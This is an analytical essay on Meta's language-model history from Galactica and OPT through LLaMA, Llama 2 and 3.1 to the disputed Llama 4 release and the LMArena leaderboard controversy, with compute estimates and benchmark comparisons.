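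OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Like Galactica, ChatGPT invented facts, as OpenAI admitted in its announcement, yet it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Meta had advertised Galactica as able to summarise academic literature and write encyclopedia articles, tasks in which a made-up reference is a serious failure. OpenAI offered a general conversation partner, which people could use for jokes, code and letters. ChatGPT's post-training also made it much better at doing what users asked and at declining some harmful requests. Public hostility to a flawed language model was therefore not inevitable in late 2022, and Meta's bad experience owed a lot to what it chose to release and how it presented it. The Galactica episode made Meta more cautious, and when it released the first LLaMA in February 2023, researchers had to apply for access.

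### A laboratory of small teams

One common explanation is that FAIR let its researchers choose their own projects and rewarded them for publishing papers, while a frontier model needs a large group working for years on one design. The way Meta developed its two models of 2022 fits this explanation. The OPT paper credits a single person, Susan Zhang, with the initial planning. Galactica came from the team behind Papers with Code, a website that links research papers to their software. The two groups had different aims and collected different data, and neither produced a larger successor.

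The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors and the OPT paper has 19, but team size was only part of OpenAI's advantage. OpenAI had also made language models central to the company and kept building on each one. Meta's researchers could get enough processors for one big experiment, but only a senior manager could have committed far more to a series of models and refused other projects to do so.

The complaint about papers is less convincing. The OPT team copied a two-year-old model and spent weeks replacing broken machines, which is a poor way to earn academic credit. DeepMind also published a great deal, including the Chinchilla results that helped its competitors. A laboratory can evidently write papers and build leading models if somebody coordinates the larger projects.

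### LeCun's view of language models

LeCun did not think that larger language models would lead to human-level AI, and he still doesn't. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) traces this argument to the beginning of the ChatGPT era, but he had already proposed an alternative in June 2022. He wanted machines to learn how the world changes by predicting an abstract description of what will happen next, without the unpredictable details. The machines could then use these predictions to plan their actions.

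LeCun argues that text contains only a small part of what people know. Young children learn that unsupported objects fall long before they can read, and they do it by watching and touching things. He has also argued that a model which writes one token at a time will accumulate errors. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and that these errors are independent. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then:

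(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would have only a 37% chance of containing no errors. The calculation is weak because it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. A model can correct a mistake a few lines later, and reasoning models often reach correct answers after many thousands of tokens. The argument about physical experience is harder to dismiss, but it concerns what it takes to match a human in general, and a model could fall well short of that and still be the best language model.

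LeCun's opinion probably had some effect. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was among the strongest advocates of training larger models, and Meta had no equally prominent scientist making that case to Zuckerberg. But LeCun defended Galactica in public, and his colleagues trained both of Meta's large models while he held these views, so he didn't prevent such work.

### The 2022 reorganisation and the metaverse

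On 2 June 2022, a month after releasing OPT-175B, Meta broke up its central AI organisation. Most applied teams went to the product groups they served, such as advertising and recommendations. FAIR moved into the research arm of Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Jerome Pesenti, who had run the central organisation for more than four years and helped plan the change, left the company.

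In the announcement, Meta (2022) said that a central organisation found it hard to work closely enough with product teams, and promised that FAIR's mission would not change. A new group of AI leaders from across the company, led by Pineau, would review progress. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) noted that Google and Microsoft also wanted to spread AI through their companies instead of confining it to research units.

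This was a reasonable way to improve advertising and news feeds, since each of those systems has an obvious owner. A general language model doesn't, because it could help every product without being essential to any, so no product group had a strong reason to fund one under the new structure. The reorganisation can't explain why Meta was behind in May 2022, when OPT-175B was already finished, but it may have slowed the company in the months before ChatGPT. Zuckerberg partly reversed the reorganisation in February 2023 by setting up a central team for generative AI.

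Zuckerberg's main interest at the time was the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter with headsets and glasses, and FAIR's new place in the company also reflected that. He had renamed the company after the metaverse in October 2021, about a week before the OPT-175B run began. Goldman writes that Meta had no big plans for a consumer chatbot while Zuckerberg was focused on the metaverse.

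Meta could afford to train large language models despite its spending on the metaverse. Reality Labs, its metaverse division, made an operating loss of about $13.7 billion in 2022. The OPT-175B run used roughly 1.4 million processor-hours, which would have cost about $6 million at $4 an hour. Meta could have paid for a hundred such runs with less than 5% of the division's loss. But the few people who could have ordered them had little attention to spare.

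Even without the metaverse, language models would have faced strong competition for Meta's computing power from recommendation systems. TikTok was taking users' time, and Apple's new privacy rules had made it harder to target advertisements. Better recommendation systems could help with both problems and directly affected revenue. In February 2023 the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that "basically all" of Meta's AI capacity was going to advertisements, feeds and short videos, in remarks quoted by Reuters (2023). Four people told Reuters that Meta had not made generative AI products a priority until after ChatGPT's release. A company spokesman replied that several teams had been building them for more than a year.

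Peter Thiel, a longtime board member, warned Zuckerberg before leaving in 2022 that the company was too focused on the metaverse and complacent about its main business, according to two of Reuters' sources. He was worried about TikTok, though people sometimes treat this as a missed warning about AI. If Zuckerberg had taken his advice, Meta might have put even more of its processors into recommending videos.

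### CPUs and an abandoned chip

Meta's data centres were badly prepared for modern AI, according to an April 2023 Reuters investigation based on an internal memo and interviews with 12 people. Until 2022 Meta ran most of its AI work on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips found in ordinary servers. A neural network consists largely of multiplications that can happen at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do thousands of them at once, so they are much faster for this work, though each one costs more.

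Meta had also designed its own chip for inference, which means running trained models. By 2021, CPUs combined with the new chip were proving slower and less efficient than GPUs. In 2022, Meta cancelled plans to use the chip widely and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's GPUs. Google had been using its own AI chips since 2015.

Meta had to redesign its data centres as well as buy GPUs, because GPUs use more power, produce more heat and need very fast connections between them. The new buildings needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity. Meta paused or cancelled data centre projects in four places while it changed the designs, and its capital spending rose by about $4 billion a quarter. In a September 2022 memo, the new head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, wrote that the company had "a significant gap in our tooling, workflows and processes" for developing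 AI.

These mistakes were expensive, but they mostly concerned recommendation models rather than language models. SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip industry, says that Meta relied too heavily on CPUs for its smaller recommendation models. The abandoned chip, which Meta designed in 2020, was also for recommendations, choosing advertisements and other content for news feeds, as Paul and Nellis reported for Reuters in May 2023. Recommendation models spend much of their time looking up entries in enormous tables, so CPU servers with plenty of ordinary memory made more sense for them than for a language model.

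FAIR had enough GPUs to train a better model than OPT-175B. It had trained that model on rented machines, and in January 2022 Meta also announced a research cluster with 6,080 A100 processors, about six times as many as the OPT run used. The shortage of GPUs elsewhere in the company probably increased competition for them, and the state of Meta's data centres would have made it hard to offer a large chatbot to billions of users.

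### Did Meta lack conviction?

Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer in June 2025, gave a broader explanation in Core Memory's interview *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, published on 13 May 2026. He thought Meta had lacked conviction about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost all intellectual work, while other laboratories had believed it was achievable and organised themselves around building it.

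Wang has an interest in blaming a lack of belief. He was not at Meta in 2022, and Meta hired him from the data company Scale AI as part of a deal that Core Memory values at $14 billion. When Zuckerberg announced the appointment, he told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight", according to a memo obtained by Fortune (2025). If Meta's problem was a lack of belief, hiring a leader who believes would solve it. This explanation also lets Wang avoid criticising particular technical decisions, some of which his new colleagues had made.

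Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, is a better witness because he was there and his account reflects badly on his own leadership. In *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said that until Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, the company had treated AI as "one of our bets". But he too was speaking in hindsight, and he was defending Meta's much greater spending on AI in 2026. Li's statement about computing capacity is stronger evidence because she made it in February 2023, before anyone needed to explain Llama 4.

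Conviction about superintelligence may not have mattered much, though. FAIR had named human-level intelligence as a goal from the start, but that didn't lead Meta to train a leading language model. Zuckerberg could have been sceptical about superintelligence and still backed such a model if he had expected people to want a chatbot. Google's experience also counts against a simple version of Wang's explanation. DeepMind had pursued general intelligence since 2010, and Google had better language models than Meta in 2022, yet OpenAI beat Google to a popular chatbot.

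Meta was also trying to build large models before ChatGPT came out. Zhang and colleagues mention that Meta had already released a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, which its researchers described in December 2021. The size is misleading, because the model needed only about as much computing per token as an ordinary one with 6.7 billion parameters. But it gave Meta early experience with a design that most leading laboratories later adopted. Meta did not keep that advantage. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that mixture of experts was one of the techniques on which Meta had fallen behind by the time of Llama 4.

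## Did the Llama models close the gap in 2023 and 2024?

The Llama models briefly closed most of the gap. The first LLaMA, released in February 2023, roughly matched the best research models of 2022, but OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 less than three weeks later. By July 2024, Llama 3.1 was close to the best models that OpenAI and Anthropic sold, though it still trailed on hard science questions and programming. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September, and Meta had nothing comparable.

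### LLaMA

DeepMind's Chinchilla research had shown how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this approach ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Training a small model for longer than DeepMind recommended uses training compute less efficiently, but the model then needs less compute each time someone uses it. DeepMind's results implied training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens, but the LLaMA team found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

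The team trained models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the two smaller ones on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. All the text came from public sources, mostly web pages. The 13-billion-parameter model processed about 77 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3 and OPT-175B. Its training compute was:

6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion = 7.8 × 10²² operations

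LLaMA-13B took about a quarter as much computation to train as GPT-3, but it did better on most of the tests that Touvron and colleagues reported. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, it scored 46.9% to GPT-3's 43.9%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, it scored 78.1% to GPT-3's 60.5%. GPT-3 was about a point better on two tests of everyday physical and scientific knowledge. Most of the margins were small, but LLaMA-13B had less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-3 and could run on a single GPU.

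Training the 65-billion-parameter model, LLaMA-65B, took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, only 1.7 times as many as OPT-175B, and about three weeks on 2,048 A100 processors. Google's PaLM had used more than four times as much compute as LLaMA-65B. LLaMA-65B was competitive with PaLM and Chinchilla on common-sense and reading tests, but it scored 63.4% on MMLU, compared with 67.5% for Chinchilla and 69.3% for PaLM. Touvron and colleagues suggested that it scored lower because it had trained on only 177 GB of books and academic papers, while the other models had trained on up to 2 TB of books.

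LLaMA is good evidence that Meta could train models efficiently. But GPT-3 was almost three years old when LLaMA came out, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, 23 points higher than Meta's best model.

### The leak

Meta let researchers apply for LLaMA's parameters but did not license them for commercial use. About a week after the announcement, a copy appeared on the message board 4chan, according to a Fast Company article quoted in Siegler's *Meta's Complicated AI Context*. Meta filed takedown requests, but copies kept spreading. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to criticise the release and warn that people could use the model for fraud, malware and harassment.

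Outsiders quickly started improving the model. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes two examples. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of following instructions, which they had generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. QLoRA made fine-tuning possible with far less memory. It compresses the original parameters to four bits each, keeps them fixed during training, and trains only a small set of added parameters.

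According to Siegler, Google engineer Luke Sernau wrote in an internal memo that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". This was partly true. Outsiders made LLaMA easier to adapt and run, but Alpaca was trained to follow instructions using outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and copying that model was unlikely to produce a better one.

Siegler argues that Meta adopted openness as the strategy for its language models only after the leak. The original restrictions support this, although FAIR's history of giving away software such as PyTorch made the strategy easy to adopt. LeCun told Goldman that he and other leaders were surprised by how many developers and companies wanted the model. A law firm, for example, could train its own version and keep control of it.

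### Llama 2

The central generative AI team that Zuckerberg had set up in February 2023 became known as the GenAI group. He chose Ahmad Al-Dahle to lead it. Al-Dahle, a former Apple executive, had come to Meta to work on the metaverse. The group took over the Llama models from FAIR.

Meta's leaders discussed in weekly calls whether to release the next model openly. LeCun and Pineau favoured this because they expected outside developers to improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone. Other executives worried that Meta would struggle to charge for something it had given away, and might be legally liable if somebody used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg consulted people on every side and then decided to release it.

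Llama 2 came out on 18 July 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Its licence allowed commercial use but excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which mainly meant Meta's largest competitors. Goldman describes Facebook and Instagram posts as part of the training data and a competitive advantage, but *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states that the training text included nothing from Meta's products or services.

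Meta trained all the Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens. The largest was close to GPT-3.5 in general knowledge and school mathematics but far behind GPT-4 in both. It scored 68.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and GPT-4 86.4%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the same model scored 29.9%, GPT-3.5 48.1% and GPT-4 67.0%.

The weakness in programming was partly deliberate. In April 2024, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, that Meta hadn't prioritised code for Llama 2 because people would rarely ask Meta AI programming questions in WhatsApp. The company later found that training on code also improved its models' reasoning about other subjects. This supports the strategic-drift explanation, since Meta neglected an important skill because of how it planned to use the model. But Zuckerberg was speaking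 nine months after the results, and he may have described the weakness as a choice because that was less embarrassing than a failure.

Meta's lead didn't last even in small open-weight models. Mistral, a French company that two of LLaMA's authors co-founded in the spring of 2023, released a 7-billion-parameter model that September. According to the survey, it beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark Mistral tested. Mistral was a few months old, so a late start can't explain why Meta fell behind in small models.

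### How Meta came to own so many GPUs

In the summer of 2022, Zuckerberg and his senior managers spent five hours reviewing Meta's computing capacity, according to *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (Paul, Hu and colleagues, 2023). A year later, Meta was one of Nvidia's two largest customers for the H100, then its most advanced AI chip.

Zuckerberg told Patel that this began with Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook. Meta had mostly shown people posts from accounts they followed, which gave its software thousands of candidates to rank. To compete with TikTok, it began recommending posts from strangers and had to choose among hundreds of millions. It didn't have enough GPUs to train the models for this as quickly as Zuckerberg wanted. He decided to order enough for Reels and the news feed, then to double the order in case something else came along, a decision he said "came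 from being behind". He expected the next use to involve training large models too, but probably for recommending content.

His account is plausible, since it fits what Reuters reported about Meta's 2022 orders and he doesn't claim to have foreseen ChatGPT. The order gave Meta a big advantage once every laboratory wanted the same chips. In May 2023, Patel and Wong predicted in *Meta's Bizarre AI Infrastructure Choice Costs Them $100s of Millions* that Meta would buy more H100s that year than any other company. *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent against Google* (Kahn, 2024) later reported industry analysts' estimates that Meta and Microsoft had each received 150,000 in 2023, three times as many as any other customer. Google relied mainly on its own chips. Google and Microsoft also had to share their H100s with cloud customers, while Meta had no cloud customers.

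In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would have 350,000 H100s, and computing power equal to 600,000 including its other chips. He also said Meta's future products would require "building full general intelligence". This was a change of direction for the company's managers. Kahn notes that Pesenti, who ran Meta's AI organisation until 2022, used to dismiss the idea as "technobabble".

Most of these chips did not go to the language models, because Meta also needed GPUs to train its recommendation models and run AI for billions of users. It built two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each for its largest training runs. Llama 3.1 used up to 16,000 GPUs at once, roughly a tenth of the H100s Meta had received in 2023. In April 2024 Zuckerberg said training this model was taking up the GPUs Meta would have needed to make smaller versions. But from 2023, Meta's supply of chips was as good as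 almost anyone's, so a general shortage can't explain later disappointments.

### Llama 3 and 3.1

Meta released the first two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. It had trained them on about 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter for the smaller one. Zuckerberg said the 8-billion-parameter model was nearly as good as the largest Llama 2. The 70-billion-parameter model was still improving when Meta stopped training it, partly to free GPUs for early work on Llama 4.

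The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, followed on 23 July as part of Llama 3.1. Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, chose its size by experiment. They trained many small models, using at most 10²² operations for each, and found the best balance between size and text at every budget. They then fitted a curve:

best number of tokens = A × Cᵅ

Here C is the training compute, A is a constant and α came out at about 0.53. With ten times as much compute, a laboratory should therefore use about 3.4 times as many tokens and 3 times as many parameters. For a budget 3,800 times larger than the largest experiment, the curve recommended 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta used 405 billion and 15.6 trillion, so the training compute was:

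6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about 45 times as much as the largest Llama 2 model took. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with about 280 billion active parameters, trained on about 13 trillion tokens, which gives nearly the same result. If these estimates are right, Meta used about 1.8 times as much compute as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 almost two years earlier.

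Grattafiori and colleagues gave Llama 3 a dense design, in which every token passes through all the parameters, because they thought a mixture of experts would be less stable to train. They report that Llama 3 did better than the open-weight mixture-of-experts models of the time, and that more complex designs were not worth the trouble in early experiments.

The run went very well despite frequent failures. Over one 54-day period, 419 unexpected failures interrupted it, almost eight a day, and about 78% of them came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The machines still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Software handled nearly all of the failures, and engineers had to step in significantly only three times. The OPT-175B team, with a sixteenth as many processors, had needed at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The model's error rarely jumped during this run,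 and engineers never had to intervene to correct a jump.

The cautious choice of a dense architecture was therefore defensible for this model. But a dense model of this size is expensive to run, and Meta missed a chance to learn how to train a large mixture-of-experts model, which it would have to do for Llama 4.

### How close was Llama 3.1?

Meta compared the 405-billion-parameter model with a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and with the two strongest models on the market, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives some of the results, in per cent, from Grattafiori and colleagues. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains science questions that experts wrote to be difficult even with a search engine. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as to write a minimum number of words.

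| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with five examples | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MATH | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| IFEval | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

On the 16 tests in Meta's main comparison, Llama 3.1 beat GPT-4 on 14. It beat GPT-4o on nine and lost on seven. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it won eight, lost six and tied one, with no Claude result for the remaining test. These counts slightly overstate Llama's performance, because some of its wins came on easy tests where all four models scored above 94%. On GPQA, a harder test, it was 8.3 points behind Claude.

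Meta also had people compare answers to about 7,000 prompts. Llama 3.1 did about as well as GPT-4 and had mixed results against the two newer models. It did better than Claude on English prompts but worse on coding and reasoning.

Meta ran these tests itself, but it took steps to limit bias. A separate team prepared the pretraining data and had strong incentives to keep benchmark questions out of it, and the people building the models could not see the prompts for the human comparisons. Even so, Grattafiori and colleagues could not reliably estimate how much overlap with the training text had raised the scores on MMLU and HumanEval.

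Independent evidence was also favourable. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, Llama 3.1 ranked close behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the summer of 2024. However, voters respond to tone and layout as well as accuracy. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark.

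Meta had narrowed the gap considerably by July 2024. Its best model trailed the leader on MMLU by 23 points in March 2023, 17.5 points with Llama 2 and 2.6 points with Llama 3.1. The last figure probably understates the remaining gap, because the leading models' scores were nearing the maximum. Still, a laboratory that started late and then acquired the necessary chips and experience should improve in roughly this way, so the record up to that point is consistent with the late-entry explanation.

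### Why give the models away?

Zuckerberg explained why Meta gave its models away in an essay published on the day Llama 3.1 was released. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving away a model doesn't cost it sales as it would OpenAI. He also wanted Meta to have access to the best technology without depending on a competitor's closed system, because Apple and Google had long been able to restrict Meta's phone apps through their app stores. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, told Goldman that a free model could also stop one or two companies from controlling access to AI.

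The other main reason was that outsiders would improve the models at their own expense. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, called the policy "a stroke of genius" and thought Meta would have taken much longer to catch up without it. This probably gives outsiders too much credit, since Grattafiori and colleagues attribute Llama 3's improvement mainly to better data and more training, both of which Meta paid for. But outsiders helped with tools. PagedAttention, a way of managing memory that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere had tested on OPT and LLaMA, more than doubled how fast Meta could generate answers for one stage of post-training.

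By November 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, said that over 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. But Meta was giving the models away, even to companies as large as Goldman Sachs and AT&T, and they brought in little money directly. Abhishek Nagaraj, who teaches at Berkeley's business school, called this policy "the big puzzle" and found it hard to justify economically. Meta expected capital spending of up to $40 billion in 2024, and some investors couldn't see when revenue would justify the cost. Even Khajuria warned that investors might lose patience if growth hadn't accelerated by early 2026.

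Competitors benefited too, including DeepSeek, whose first general language model largely followed LLaMA's design. Meta's openness also depended on its own interests, which could change. By July 2025, Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025).

### o1 changes the target

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, 51 days after Meta released Llama 3.1. In OpenAI's tests on the hardest GPQA questions, GPT-4o scored about 51% and o1-preview about 73%. Meta had almost caught up with GPT-4o, but OpenAI now had a model that was far better at science and mathematics.

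OpenAI had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. For Llama 3.1, Meta had mostly used a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers that people have ranked and adjusts the model to make the better one more likely. Grattafiori and colleagues also tried a reinforcement-learning algorithm and found that the simpler method needed less compute and gave better results, especially on following instructions. This was a sensible way to build a chatbot, but it gave Meta little practice in training a model to work through long problems, which had just become the most productive way to improve one.

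Meta was already training Llama 4 by then. Goldman reported in November 2024 that the company was using a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs for it, at least six times as many as it had used for Llama 3.1.

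## What went wrong with Llama 4?

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It had reportedly delayed them several times because they missed its technical targets, according to The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Open-Weight Multimodal Models* (2025). Both were cheap to run and did well on some standard benchmarks, but were poor at editing code and following long stories. Neither was a reasoning model. Meta also advertised Maverick with a score from a different version, and it never released Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

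### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

For Llama 4, Meta switched to a mixture of experts, the design it had rejected for Llama 3. It also trained the models on text, images and video together, using more than 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as before. The table gives the figures Meta announced, mostly in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025).

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Claimed context length | Status in April 2025 |
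|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | 10 million tokens | Released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | 1 million tokens | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Not announced | Still in training |

A model's context length is the amount of text it can take in at once. Scout's was ten million tokens, or roughly 75 long novels, compared with 128,000 tokens for Llama 3. Meta trained Scout on passages of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on the model's design to handle passages about 40 times as long. Meta's evidence that this worked included "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a tester hides a fact in a long text and asks the model to find it.

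Meta used Behemoth as a teacher for the smaller models. In this method, called distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. This tells the student more than the one token that actually came next. It also let Meta build Maverick with little computation of its own. Meta trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, so its training compute was:

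6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Training Maverick took about a seventeenth of the computation used for Llama 3.1's largest model. Behemoth needed far more. If it processed 30 trillion tokens, it took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 1.4 times as many as Llama 3.1's largest model. Meta reported training Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs, each doing 390 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the run would have taken about 48 days without interruptions. Meta clearly had enough computing power, since 32,000 GPUs was less than a third of the cluster that Goldman had described the previous November.

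Meta had also changed its post-training since Llama 3.1. It now trained the models on a small number of example answers, then used a longer stage of reinforcement learning, followed by a little direct preference optimisation. Its engineers had found that too many examples made a model explore fewer approaches during reinforcement learning, which hurt its reasoning, coding and mathematics. So they removed more than half of the examples for the smaller models and 95% for Behemoth. But Meta still had no reasoning model, almost seven months after OpenAI released o1-preview. According to heise online's *Llama 4*, Meta said that a model called Llama 4 Reasoning would follow soon.

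### Meta's results and independent tests

In Meta's own comparisons, Maverick beat GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a wide range of benchmarks. It roughly matched the latest version of DeepSeek-V3 on reasoning and coding, with less than half the active parameters. Meta also claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. However, Meta called Behemoth state of the art only among models without reasoning training. Google had released a stronger reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in late March.

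Some independent results were close to Meta's. Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points on its index, compared with 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for the new DeepSeek-V3, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Maverick's price was as low as a tenth of GPT-4o's. Artificial Analysis later raised Maverick's score to 50 and Scout's from 36 to 43, because it had been marking correct answers wrong if they began with "The best answer is".

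Maverick was also an improvement on Llama 3.1. It scored 67% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest set of GPQA science questions, compared with 51% for Llama 3.1, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. But the gap on Epoch's overall index was small, with Maverick at 132 and Llama 3.1 at 128. Llama 3.1 came out a month after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored two points below it. Maverick beat Sonnet by only two points, more than nine months after Sonnet's release, and ranked 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time.

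Llama 4 Maverick ranked lower on private tests than on public ones. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, published its results two days after the release in *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025). Maverick ranked fifth of 27 models on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, whose questions are public. On Vals AI's private questions, it ranked 28th of 34 in tax and 37th of 54 in contract law. One would expect this gap if Meta had fitted its models to public benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that Meta did so, because the models may simply be worse at law and tax than at science.

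Coding results varied even more. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes a benchmark of 225 difficult programming exercises in six languages. A model that fails an exercise sees the test results and gets a second attempt, so the benchmark measures how well it edits and corrects code. Maverick solved 15.6%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, solved 60.4%. A much smaller Chinese model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, also did slightly better than Maverick. But Saplin pointed out in *Llama 4* that Maverick beat both Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 on the coding part of another benchmark, LiveBench. Maverick could evidently do some kinds of programming well, but it wasn't reliable at correcting code.

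The long-context results were the most embarrassing. Epoch AI describes Fiction.liveBench, a test from the story website Fiction.live, as 36 questions about 30 stories, each shortened to several lengths. A model has to keep track of how events change over time, or what a character knows that the reader doesn't, which is much harder than finding one hidden sentence. At 120,000 tokens, about one-eightieth of the length Meta had advertised for Scout, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%.

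The gap of more than 60 points is too large to be explained by the test's weaknesses and Gemini's advantage from reasoning training. The test has so few questions that small differences in scores mean little, and Saplin complained that Fiction.live had published neither its code nor a technical report.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the GenAI group, denied that Meta had trained on test questions and blamed the uneven results on companies that had not yet set up the models properly on their servers. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, worried that a setup problem had also affected his own trial of Scout, which summarised a long discussion poorly. Such problems may have lowered some of the first scores, but they are a poor explanation for Maverick's low position on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

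### The version on LMArena

Meta announced that Maverick had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" and, as The Verge reported, noted further down in its documentation that it had optimised this version "for conversationality". This was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

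A rating on LMArena depends on who a model beats as well as how often it wins. On the usual scale, the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

On LMArena, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. In the more than 2,000 contests that LMArena published, the experimental Maverick wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth when LMArena statistically corrected for length and formatting.

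In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena promised to change its rules and added the downloadable Maverick to the site. By 12 April, that version ranked 32nd. It was behind older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AINews.

The fall to 32nd place makes the released model look worse than it was. Neighbouring models often had nearly equal scores, and the same list put the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ranking few programmers would have agreed with. But Meta had chosen to promote Maverick with this leaderboard, and a customer who trusted the rating would have downloaded a model that hadn't received it.

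Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of customised versions and was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in the company's defence that LMArena had not expressly forbidden customised models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. These facts make it less clear that Meta broke the rules, but they don't explain why it advertised a product with the score of a version it wasn't releasing.

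### How much does it help to test 27 versions?

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader criticism of the website, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They collected records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 organisations between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled about 5,800 contests themselves and identified the makers of unnamed models from the models' answers about their own identity. They found 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025 alone, and 10 from Google between January and March. Meta had 43 when the separate leaderboard for models that handle images was included.

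Testing many versions and publishing only the best score produces an inflated rating, even if all the versions are equally good. Every rating contains some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. The highest of many ratings will probably belong to a version that was lucky. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is:

expected best score = average score + m × σ

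Here σ is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the ratings. The multiplier m increases with the number of versions, from 1.54 for 10 versions to 1.87 for 20 and about 2 for 27.

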